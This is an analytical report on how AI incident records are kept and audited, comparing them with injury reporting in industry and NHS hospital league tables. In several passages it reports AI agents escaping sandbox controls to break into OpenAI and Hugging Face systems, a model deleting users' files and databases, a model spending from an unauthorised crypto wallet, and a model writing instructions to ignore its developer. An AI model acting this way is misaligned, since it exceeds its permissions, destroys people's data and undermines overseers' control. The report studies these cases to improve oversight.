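# How Auditing Incident Records Shapes What AI Failures Organisations Report

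## Incident records and the people who audit them

Incident reporting means recording events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, and sharing the record outside the organisation. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have done this for decades, but companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have only just started. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened a public page for cases of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the page by mid-October.

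Outsiders use incident records to judge how safe a company is, but an empty record is hard to interpret. The company may have had no incidents, or it may have had many and either failed to notice them or kept quiet about them.

OpenAI's own record has had both blind and silent gaps. In one week of October, the company added four cases that had happened in June. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September, so it could not have included those three in July, however candid it was. The silent gap came to light in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not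 publicly disclosed the episode.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of press reports, describes a case of harm in which an OpenAI model deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. Breaking a limit counts as an incident even if nobody can identify much damage. In one case on OpenAI's page, a model under test paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

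A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, often because of luck or somebody else's safeguard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of a model that makes a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms then remove before it spreads. If the developer had forbidden the model to make deepfakes, breaking that limit would already make this an incident, so the boundary between the two categories is not clear-cut. A near miss does require an event. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) carries the label "hazard" because the company had only warned of what its future models might do.

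A serious incident is one that causes or could cause grave harm, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

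Others define incidents differently. Wei and Heim include near misses, while the OECD requires actual harm and most legal definitions are narrower still. The choice of definition can change a count several times over. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, so a hospital that listed only harmful events would show less than a fifth of the total. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

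Auditors also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe an unreleased model whose summaries of its own work included instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and disclosed them as one incident. That may well be sensible, but another firm could truthfully report 27 incidents.

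An incident record is the set of incidents and near misses that an organisation shows to outsiders. Assurance is an outsider's judgement that the organisation is safe enough, made through an audit, rating, certificate or insurance underwriting. The assurer is whoever makes that judgement.

### From incidents to reports

A simple identity connects what happened to what the assurer sees:

reports = incidents × detection share × reporting share + invented reports

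The detection share is the fraction of incidents that the organisation itself notices. The reporting share is the fraction of noticed incidents that it reports. Invented reports describe events that did not happen, or that the firm provoked so as to have something to report. Take two imaginary firms that invent nothing:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Detection share | 80% | 20% |
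| Incidents noticed | 80 | 60 |
| Reporting share | 75% | 50% |
| Reports | 60 | 30 |

Firm B looks twice as safe as Firm A because it shows 30 incidents to Firm A's 60, but it has three times as many, 300 to Firm A's 100. An assurer who knew both shares for each firm could recover these totals by dividing the incidents shown by the proportion they represent, which is 60% for Firm A (0.8 × 0.75) and 10% for Firm B (0.2 × 0.5). But the assurer usually has only the incidents shown, in the bottom row. Even Firm B may not know its detection share, since it would have to count the incidents it missed.

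Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose Firm B buys better monitoring and its detection share rises from 20% to 80%. Its reports rise from 30 to 120, though the number of incidents has not changed. If it instead keeps its old monitoring and halves its incidents through better engineering, its reports fall from 30 to 15. It could produce the same fall for much less money by leaving the engineering alone and halving its reporting share. And if the assurer gives credit for reporting, Firm B can match Firm A's total by inventing 30 small incidents.

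The one useful figure for the detection share at real AI companies gives only an upper bound. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors therefore detected about 62% of the incidents that were found, and a smaller share of all incidents if some went unnoticed. The figure also covers service failures in general, so it may be of little use for estimating how often monitors catch an agent that hides what it is doing.

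The reporting share depends on a chain of decisions inside the firm. OpenAI published its procedure in September 2026 as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. As Fried and Sabin describe the procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI discloses cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details further. An employee whom the reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership.

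This is more procedure than most of the industry has made public, and it is voluntary. But Fried and Sabin don't mention any step where an outsider sees the cases that employees flagged but reviewers dropped, and without those cases, the reporting share is unknown. The slow track also covers the cases an assurer would most want to see early, because incidents that reach a third party are more likely to be serious.

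### Who reads the record

Regulators use incident reports to decide whether to investigate, order changes or impose a fine, but they often have little information to work with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules were missing more often for serious incident reporting than for any other area it mapped. Where a duty to report exists, the public may not benefit directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

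An auditor decides whether to vouch for a firm's controls and what to examine first. Insurers decide whether to cover the firm and at what price, and Wei and Heim list estimating risk for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. An insurer who set prices by the raw incident count would charge Firm B less than Firm A. Business customers choose a supplier and decide how much access its model should have to their files. The public decides whom to trust and what to ask of legislators, usually based on what the company or a journalist has published.

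Some raters assess companies' written policies without looking at incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip maker NVIDIA 75% for having defined escalation procedures, based on passages in its written safety framework, so a firm can earn that score before it has handled any incidents.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that AI developers have an incentive to report mainly good outcomes. Regularly sharing incidents can, over time, give evidence that a developer finds and acknowledges them, they wrote, but proving that none are missing would need "additional mechanisms". Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues reproduce the passage in their guide to incident reporting.

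### Learning and judging

Whether a firm fills in its record honestly depends partly on what the recipient will do with it. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, among them aviation, nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals, and described them along seven dimensions. The most important is the policy goal. A system for learning collects reports so that people can prevent the next accident. A system for accountability, or judging, collects them so that somebody can answer for the last one. The other dimensions tend to follow from that choice:

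| Dimension | Options | Usual choice for learning | Usual choice for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, accountability | Prevent a repeat | Assign responsibility |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Employees or companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies or citizens, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Any | Any |
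| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Near misses as well as harm | Mostly severe harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential or anonymous | Open or confidential for companies |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing of lessons | Audit, penalties |

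A "situation" here is a hazard that the outside world is exposed to, such as a dangerous capability in a model that anyone can use. An incident is a safety incident if the system harms people or things outside it, and a security incident if an outsider attacks the system. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably both, depending on whose system one considers.

Some reporting systems serve both learning and enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs voluntary programmes for airline employees that are meant for learning but can still lead to regulatory action. Wei and Heim found such systems to be rare, because the two goals require opposite designs. Pilots stop making voluntary reports if those reports go straight to an agency that can fine them. Aviation therefore has several systems. Airlines must tell the regulator about certain accidents, while crews can report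 smaller matters in confidence to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes a similar case. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) proposes keeping voluntary sharing separate from formal incident reporting and sending most near misses through the voluntary channel. The Forum warns that if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". A narrow legal duty would suit its members, so its view of where the line should fall deserves some skepticism. But the incentive it describes is real, and Wei and Heim document fear of liability as a common reason for not reporting incidents in other industries.

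OpenAI's disclosure page doesn't fit neatly with either of the two goals. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was publishing voluntarily to share what it was learning and to inform future standards, which is the purpose of a learning system. But the page is public and names the company, so anyone with power over OpenAI can read it. By then, according to The Next Web, fifteen US states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved. A company in that position has reasons to be careful about every entry as well as candid.

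### Four ways to improve a record without improving safety

Selective disclosure means reporting some known incidents and withholding others because of how they will look. The identity does not show this, because the reporting share is an average over all noticed incidents. Suppose 76 of the 80 incidents Firm A noticed were minor and four were serious. If it reports 60 minor ones and no serious ones, its reporting share is still 75% and its record still has 60 entries.

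Staging adds to the last term of the identity. The firm invents or provokes an incident so that it has something to report and resolve. Provoking failures is also ordinary good practice in AI testing, where staff deliberately attack a model to find its weak points. It becomes staging when the purpose is to create an entry for the record.

Reclassification means relabelling a real incident, either from serious to minor or from reportable to not reportable. Wei and Heim give an example from cybersecurity. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

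A firm conceals an event when it acts to stop outsiders from finding it, beyond just leaving it off a list. It might deny the event to an auditor who asks, or keep no documents that an auditor could request. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately document less. Documenting less lowers the detection share as well as the reporting share, because the firm's own staff can't reconstruct what happened.

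## Whether more reported incidents mean a safer organisation

Some safety specialists now see a high count of reported injuries as a better sign than a low one, because a low count may only mean that people are keeping quiet. Many insurers, regulators and customers still reward workplaces with low counts. Managers also disagree about whether more reports are a good sign. *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) cites a study of 20 industrial sites, of which eleven wanted near-miss reports to rise or hold steady, while the other nine either had no view or wanted them to fall.

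The evidence on both views comes from factories, drilling rigs, airlines and hospitals. There appears to be no comparable study of AI companies.

### Rewards for few injuries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The GAO wanted to know whether bonuses like these suppress reports.

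It distinguished rate-based schemes, which reward workers for a low number of reported injuries, from behaviour-based schemes, which reward particular actions, such as pointing out a hazard. A rate-based scheme might give each worker $100 for a year without a reported injury. Only rate-based schemes give workers a financial reason not to report an injury. If the whole team loses its bonus when one member reports a sprained wrist, workers also have a reason to pressure injured colleagues not to report.

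There was little direct research on the question. GAO reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety and found only two that measured the effect of incentive schemes on reporting. Neither found any effect, but they provide limited evidence. One asked nurses for their impressions of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. The other looked only at behaviour-based schemes, so it did not test rate-based schemes, which reward low injury counts. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials whom GAO interviewed thought that rate-based schemes may discourage reports. GAO also cites a study of a large retail chain, which found signs that drug tests after accidents discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. A worker deciding whether to report an injury would weigh the prospect of a drug test in much the same way as the loss of a bonus.

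The people who treat injured workers gave stronger evidence. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed a representative sample of occupational physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. More than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes avoid reporting injuries because of incentive schemes. Company officials had pressed 53% of the practitioners to play down injuries or illnesses, and workers had pressed 47%. US employers must log injuries that need more than first aid, and over a third of the practitioners had been asked to provide inadequate treatment that would keep a case off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough.

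Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of incentive schemes at the sites concerned, compared with 41% of those who had felt none. This is consistent with the schemes causing the pressure, though both might be more common at certain kinds of site. 72% of practitioners thought the schemes also motivate people to work safely. So when the injury rate falls at a site with such a scheme, part of the fall may come from fewer injuries and part from less reporting, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell how much is due to each.

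Outsiders' interest in injury rates may encourage these schemes. Among manufacturers whose prospective clients had asked for their injury rates, GAO estimated that 38% had rate-based schemes, compared with 13% of those whose clients had not asked. Company size may explain some of this gap, since 45% of large manufacturers had such schemes, compared with about 13% of small ones. Still, a supplier that might lose a contract over its injury rate has good reason to reward a low one. The federal workplace safety regulator creates a similar incentive by exempting firms with good safety systems and relatively low injury rates from routine inspections.

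Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, shows how a low count can mislead even if nobody hides anything. In April 2010 its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company then told its shareholders that by its two statistical measures 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies in the US, asked it to justify the claim, as correspondence from Transocean (2011) records. A later letter from Transocean (2011) gave these figures:

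| Measure | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Potential severity rate | 34.0 | 41.5 | 35.4 |

The injury rate fell every year while the number of deaths rose. The rate counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's employees worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 comes to about 150 cases, and nine deaths have little effect on it.

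The potential severity rate was meant to measure how bad each incident could have been. An incident scored 1 point if it could have needed minor first aid and 30 if it could have killed somebody. The fleet's total for 2010 was 7,133 points. Even if the company scored each of the nine deaths separately, they made up only 270 points, less than 4% of the total. Many minor events can outweigh a disaster on a scale like this.

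Safety made up a quarter of the executives' target bonus, and the two measures counted equally. The formula produced a safety payout of 115% of target for the year of the explosion. The board's pay committee cancelled the half based on the injury rate, which left 67.4%. In 2008 and 2009, after fewer deaths, the committee had paid nothing for safety. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the company's later apology empty. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that the executives then said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

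These figures give no reason to think that anyone concealed an injury. Crews may really have been dropping fewer tools and cutting fewer fingers, but such accidents have little to do with whether a well is under control.

### The case for rewarding reports

The psychologist James Reason made the best-known argument for encouraging reports in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). A serious accident usually requires several safeguards to fail together. Managers can't see most weak safeguards themselves, so they depend on the people who work with the hazard every day. Those people will report mistakes only if they expect fair treatment and think somebody will act on their reports. Reason therefore wanted organisations to build a reporting culture, a climate "in which people are prepared to report their errors and near-misses", as Bhattacharya quotes him.

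Amy Edmondson's hospital study is the usual evidence that such a climate raises the count. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected drug errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The units he judged more open were largely those with more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in well-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them.

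The blind interviews make this explanation fairly convincing, but eight units is a small sample. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so the study can't show that the open units were safer. The nurses also had nothing to gain from a high count, but an organisation does if its assurer gives credit for reports.

Reason's argument supports a rule that more reports are better only if organisations vary more in openness than in danger, and if the more open ones are also safer. If organisations have similar numbers of incidents but differ tenfold in how many they notice and report, ranking them by reports mostly ranks their openness. The same ranking puts the most dangerous organisation on top if they are about equally open but differ tenfold in danger.

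Bhattacharya describes two cases from the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf that show the number of reports can be a poor measure of safety. At one chemical plant, near-miss reports rose by 300% with no evidence that safety had improved. At another site, senior managers announced that many near-miss reports meant poor safety. Reports then fell, though the number of near misses probably did not.

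### Comparing counts with deaths

The natural test is to compare counts of minor incidents with an outcome that is hard to hide, such as deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang did this for US airlines in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), using the risk that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. This risk was no lower on airlines with fewer minor incidents, and if anything it was higher.

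This could mean that the airlines with more recorded incidents were better at noticing and fixing problems. But fatal crashes are too rare to compare individual airlines reliably. Barnett and Wang calculated that a passenger who took a random US domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years on average before dying in a crash. Most airlines have no fatal crash over a few years, so one crash can move an airline from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

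Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, looked for a similar relationship over time by comparing fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In construction, the fatality rate tended to be higher when non-fatal accidents were less frequent. This is a good reason not to take a falling injury rate as proof that deaths will fall, but it doesn't show that minor accidents protect anyone. There are only fifteen annual observations, and the two rates could move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, for example if workers became more likely to claim for minor injuries while better equipment prevented deaths.

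Much more data is available from English hospitals, whose staff have reported patient safety incidents to a national database since 2003. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed 18 months of reports from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the body that handled negligence claims, but they did not have lower death rates.

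Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, returned to the question with 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. For the comparison between trusts they used nearly 400,000 reports from 2011. They divided each trust's reports by its admissions and correlated the result with other measures. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated:

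| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff agree that the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | <0.01 |
| Staff get feedback on changes made after reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Staff agree that the trust punishes those involved | −0.18 | 0.03 |

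The staff-survey results weakly support Reason and Edmondson. Even the strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how trusts rank. None of the three outcomes for patients had a statistically significant link to the reporting rate. For negligence claims, neither the simple correlation nor the regression for overall reporting was significant, although the abstract describes a link between more reports and fewer claims.

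Both hospital studies found that reporting has some connection with what staff think of the safety culture and none with death rates, but they draw different conclusions. Hutchinson and colleagues emphasise that higher reporting goes with a better safety culture. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety. The National Health Service (NHS) still published a league table of hospitals' openness the following year. Howell and colleagues' advice is the better guide for an assurer who wants to know whether patients are safe.

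Their result leaves open whether reporting helps patients. Hospital death rates are a poor measure of safety because most patients who die in hospital would have died even with good care, and Howell and colleagues cite research that found only weak links between these rates and avoidable deaths. The reporting data have a worse problem. An earlier review of patients' case notes, which they also cite, suggested that the national system picked up only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A hospital that went from reporting 5% of these errors to reporting 10% would double its count even if it made no more errors than before.

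Reporting can change a lot without safety changing much. The national database received about 67,000 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and almost 1.1 million in 2013 alone. English hospitals clearly did not become many times more dangerous, but *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* says there is little evidence that they became safer either. It notes that the database had by then collected more than three times as many reports as US aviation's much older system.

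### Heinrich's triangle

Many people expect small incidents to predict serious ones because of a triangle diagram that safety managers drew from Herbert Heinrich's estimates. In 1931 Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. The diagram puts the major injury at the top and the accidents without injury along the base.

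The triangle combines two claims. The first is that the ratio is roughly constant, so someone who counts 58 minor injuries can expect about two major ones. The second is that accidents at every level have the same causes, so removing the causes of minor accidents also prevents serious ones. If both were true, a record of small incidents would be close to ideal evidence for an assurer. Small incidents are common enough to count, and an assurer could use them to estimate the rate of serious ones before anybody got badly hurt.

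Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, looked for the records behind Heinrich's figures and could not find them. Heinrich was also writing about accidents of the same kind, but managers apply his ratio to all of a company's accidents. Dividing all minor injuries by all major ones will always give some ratio, but that doesn't show that the ratio is a general law.

Suppose a plant has two hazards. Over some period, slips and falls cause 1,000 minor injuries and one death, while failures of pressure control cause 10 minor injuries and one death. If managers halve the slips and falls, minor injuries fall by about half, but expected deaths fall only from two to 1.5. If the pressure failures double, minor injuries rise by only 1%, which is easy to miss, but expected deaths rise from two to three.

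Something like this happened at Texas City. The independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. National figures also fit the critics' view. GAO reports that the rate of non-fatal injuries and illnesses in US workplaces generally declined from 1992 to 2007, but the death rate stopped falling after about 2001. Underreporting may explain part of the difference, since an employer can hide a sprain more easily than a death, but the injury count would still be a poor predictor of deaths.

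The idea of common causes is still partly true, since near misses can share their causes with actual losses, as Bhattacharya notes. A pressure alarm that fails without consequences, for example, is a useful warning about explosions. The critics object to adding that failure to a count of slips and treating the total as meaningful.

### What an honest count can tell an assurer

Even if nobody is trying to look good, an assurer can't use the number of reports to rank organisations by safety, but it can help to show whether a reporting system works at all. In Howell and colleagues' data, the median trust sent in about six reports per 100 admissions, and the middle half of trusts fell within a range only about two reports wide. A trust with half a report per 100 admissions would stand out, and the assurer should ask why. The assurer should also ask about a very high figure, which might reflect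 good reporting, bad care or both.

Comparing an organisation with its own past avoids some of these problems if its monitoring and definitions stay the same, but they often change. Transocean changed how it calculated its potential severity rate in 2009, and the new method would have raised its 2008 figure from 34.0 to 43.5. The published figures for 2008 and 2009 therefore made safety appear to have worsened, when it had improved slightly if both years were measured the same way.

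The types of incident reported can be more useful than the total. Hutchinson and colleagues found that slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of reports at hospitals that reported more, which suggests that staff there were also reporting less obvious problems. Severity labels also help, but even honest people apply them inconsistently. At one Scottish hospital, staff gave 81 of 3,142 surgical incidents the most serious label, but *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* found that 19 of the 81 did not meet the hospital's criteria.

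Serious incidents are usually too rare for an assurer to judge a firm's safety by counting them alone. If they occur independently, a firm that averages one a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year, and a firm that averages half as many has a 61% chance. A single year without a serious incident therefore does little to distinguish the two firms, even if both report everything.

For AI developers, the value of small incidents depends on whether they share causes with serious ones. The model that spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and the models that broke into Hugging Face all overstepped their limits during tests. The same tendency plausibly caused both incidents, in which case more incidents like the wallet one would be a useful warning. An assurer would learn very little about the risk of another break-in from a hundred reports of chatbots getting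 facts wrong.

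## Schemes that give credit for an incident record

Two English hospital schemes and several kinds of assurance for AI companies give credit for how an organisation handles incidents. None of them pays per report, as some workplaces with reporting quotas do. In some, a good result depends partly on the incident record, while in others it depends only on having a sound procedure:

| Scheme | What earns credit | Who supplies the evidence | What a good result brings | Record or process |
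|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS "learning from mistakes league" | Staff opinions, with a penalty for a warning sign in the incident data | Staff and hospitals | A high public ranking | Mostly opinions of the process |
| NHS Maternity Incentive Scheme | Ten safety actions, one of them reporting incidents | The hospital's board | Money | Mostly process, partly record |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Reporting procedures, promises to notify governments, published reports | Companies' documents and survey answers | A better public grade | Mostly process, partly record |
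| ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 audits | Procedures that exist and work | The company, tested by an auditor | A certificate or report for customers | Process |
| White House accord | Controls that work | The company, tested by an auditor | No set reward | Process |
| AI insurance, as its advocates propose it | Safeguards, governance and test results | The applicant | Cover at a lower price | Process and tests |

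### England's league table of openness

In March 2016 the British government ranked 230 NHS trusts in a "learning from mistakes league", which offered publicity but no money. The ministerial statement announcing it (Hansard, *NHS Learning Culture*, 2016) presented the league as information for hospitals and the public, and as part of a move from a blame culture to a learning culture.

Staff opinions counted for much more than incident reports. The calculation survives in the Lampard Inquiry's *Staff survey data taken from the 2015 NHS staff survey* (2025). It used the percentage of staff who felt able to contribute to improvements at work, their rating of the procedures for reporting errors, and their confidence in reporting unsafe practice. The two ratings ran up to 5, so the league divided the percentage by 20 to put it on the same scale, then took the average:

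score = (percentage ÷ 20 + procedures rating + confidence rating) ÷ 3

Northumbria Healthcare ranked first with a score of 3.93. This combined its two ratings, 3.92 and 3.93, with the share of staff who felt able to contribute, 78.86%, which converts to 3.94.

A trust could also collect up to five red flags. Four were for poor survey results: the three measures in the score, plus the percentage of staff who had suffered harassment, bullying or abuse from colleagues. The fifth came from the national incident database. The flags determined a trust's category, and the score then mostly determined its place within that category. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016) gives the number of trusts in each:

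| Category | Red flags | Survey results | Trusts | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | None | Top fifth on all three measures | 18 | 1–18 |
| Good | None | Not in the top fifth on all three | 102 | 19–120 |
| Significant concerns | One or two | Any | 78 | 121–198 |
| Poor reporting culture | Three or more | Any | 32 | 199–230 |

Incident data could therefore lower a trust's rank but never raise it. Tavistock and Portman, a mental health trust in London, had the highest score in the country, 4.00, but a red flag from the incident database put it 121st, one place below South Tees Hospitals, which scored 3.56 and had no flags. Twenty-nine trusts got the incident flag, and it alone kept three of them out of the top category.

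The data sheet does not show what triggered the flag, so neither a trust nor a member of the public could have used it to find out why the Tavistock had done so badly. If the trigger was a low number of reports, a trust could have avoided the flag by sending in more reports of any kind, including trivial ones. That would not have worked if the trigger was something else, such as late reports or an odd mix of severity labels.

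For another 18 trusts, mostly community services providers, the incident column held an error code instead of a result. The calculation treated the error code as if it meant no red flag. Three of these trusts (Sussex Community, Cambridgeshire Community Services and Central London Community Healthcare) reached the top category, so the government called them outstanding at openness without any result from the incident database.

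Four months before the league came out, the UK Statistics Authority (2015) judged that NHS England did not sufficiently understand how complete or accurate the incident data were. Hospitals varied in how they reported, and reporting was voluntary for incidents that caused less than moderate harm. It was sensible to give such data only a small role, but a single flag based on them could still move a trust down more than a hundred places.

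Managers can decide which incidents to send to a national database, but they have much less control over what thousands of employees write on a staff survey, so selective disclosure would have done little to raise most of a trust's score. But relying on the survey meant that the league measured what staff thought of reporting, which Howell and colleagues had found to be only weakly related to how much a trust reported.

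The scores were also close together, with all 230 trusts between 3.29 and 4.00. The six trusts ranked 58th to 63rd all scored 3.70 to two decimal places. A reader who saw only the ranks could easily have mistaken these small gaps for real differences in openness.

Pascoe and McIntosh (2016), in *Learning from mistakes*, welcomed the league as a first step but made the more basic objection that it did not measure learning at all. A hospital can admit an error without doing anything to prevent the next one, and its staff may feel involved in the wrong improvements. Pascoe and McIntosh expected the league to increase reporting but not learning, and feared that hospitals competing for rank would share fewer lessons with each other.

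The BBC's *NHS trusts ranked on learning from mistakes* reported that the chief executive of a patient safety charity welcomed the government's measures but thought nothing in them would fix hospitals' often inadequate investigations of serious incidents. The league did not score the quality of investigations, so a trust with poor ones could still rank near the top.

These were predictions, and there appears to be no study of whether the league changed trusts' reporting. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, has similarly warned that fear of being named and shamed in newer NHS league tables can distort reporting. The concern is plausible and NHS Providers knows hospitals well, but its members are the ones being ranked.

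### How the top-ranked trusts fared later

The best-known case that casts doubt on the league is Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust that runs mental health services in north-east England. It came fourth, with a score of 3.89 and no red flags. Three teenagers in its care died in 2019 and 2020, and independent investigators later found many failings in how the trust had looked after them.

One bad case among 18 does not show that the ranking was useless. Of the 18 organisations in the top group of the full *Learning from mistakes league*, eight mainly provide mental health or community services, four are specialist hospitals, and only six are general hospital trusts. Staff in a heart hospital or a community nursing service do very different work from staff in a busy general hospital, which may affect how they answer a survey about errors. Some of the gap between the top group and the rest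 could therefore come from the kind of care they provide.

Within about a year, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, gave its highest rating to four trusts in the group: Northumbria, Liverpool Heart and Chest, the Walton Centre and Birmingham Children's. But inspectors also look at staff surveys, so their ratings are not a fully independent check. Nottinghamshire Healthcare, in 12th place, did worse. A former patient of its mental health services killed three people in Nottingham in 2023, and the commission later found failings in his care.

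South Essex Partnership came 20th, just below the outstanding category, and North Essex Partnership came 218th. The Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths of mental health patients in Essex, covers both trusts. This suggests that a high rank did little to protect a trust from serious questions later. It doesn't prove that the two were equally unsafe, because falling within an inquiry's remit is not a finding of fault.

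A fair test would compare all 18 trusts with the other 212 on the same measure of harm, adjusted for the kind of patients they treat. If every trust had a one in ten chance of a major scandal over the following decade, whatever its rank, about two of the top 18 would have one. Two notorious cases are therefore consistent with a ranking that has no predictive value, but also with one that has some.

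### Paying hospitals for maternity safety

Under the Maternity Incentive Scheme, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, collects an extra contribution from each trust that provides maternity care. A trust gets its contribution back, plus a share of any money left over, if its own board certifies that it has completed ten safety actions. One action is to report all births that meet set criteria for a possible severe brain injury.

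This requirement is better designed than a reward for the number of reports, because trusts must report every case of a defined and serious kind. A trust can't make up for a missing case by reporting or inventing minor ones. In terms of the identity, the requirement rewards a reporting share of 100% for serious incidents. A trust could still misclassify a case so that it no longer met the criteria, or falsely certify that it had reported everything.

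False certificates have been a problem across the scheme. Shrewsbury and Telford, the trust at the centre of one of the worst maternity scandals in NHS history, received nearly £1 million and later had to repay it. At least seven trusts have had to return payments, and Leeds Teaching Hospitals has also had to do so.

The repayments are the clearest sign in any of these schemes that credit for safety paperwork can go to organisations that have not earned it. They are weaker evidence about incident records, because a trust that fails any of the ten actions loses the money, whether or not it hid an incident. A board may also certify something false because its managers misinformed it or because it misread the rules. But the scheme does show the risk of paying organisations for passing their own assessments, because the checks that uncovered the errors came after the money had gone out.

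### A public index of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. One indicator covers the reporting of serious incidents. For late 2025, the institute described what it had found about each company's reporting framework, promises to notify governments, public reports and sharing of information with other companies, but it did not count incidents.

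The entry on serious incident reporting frameworks was "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI has since published its framework for reporting misalignment, which the graders could assess, but they would be giving credit for having a process.

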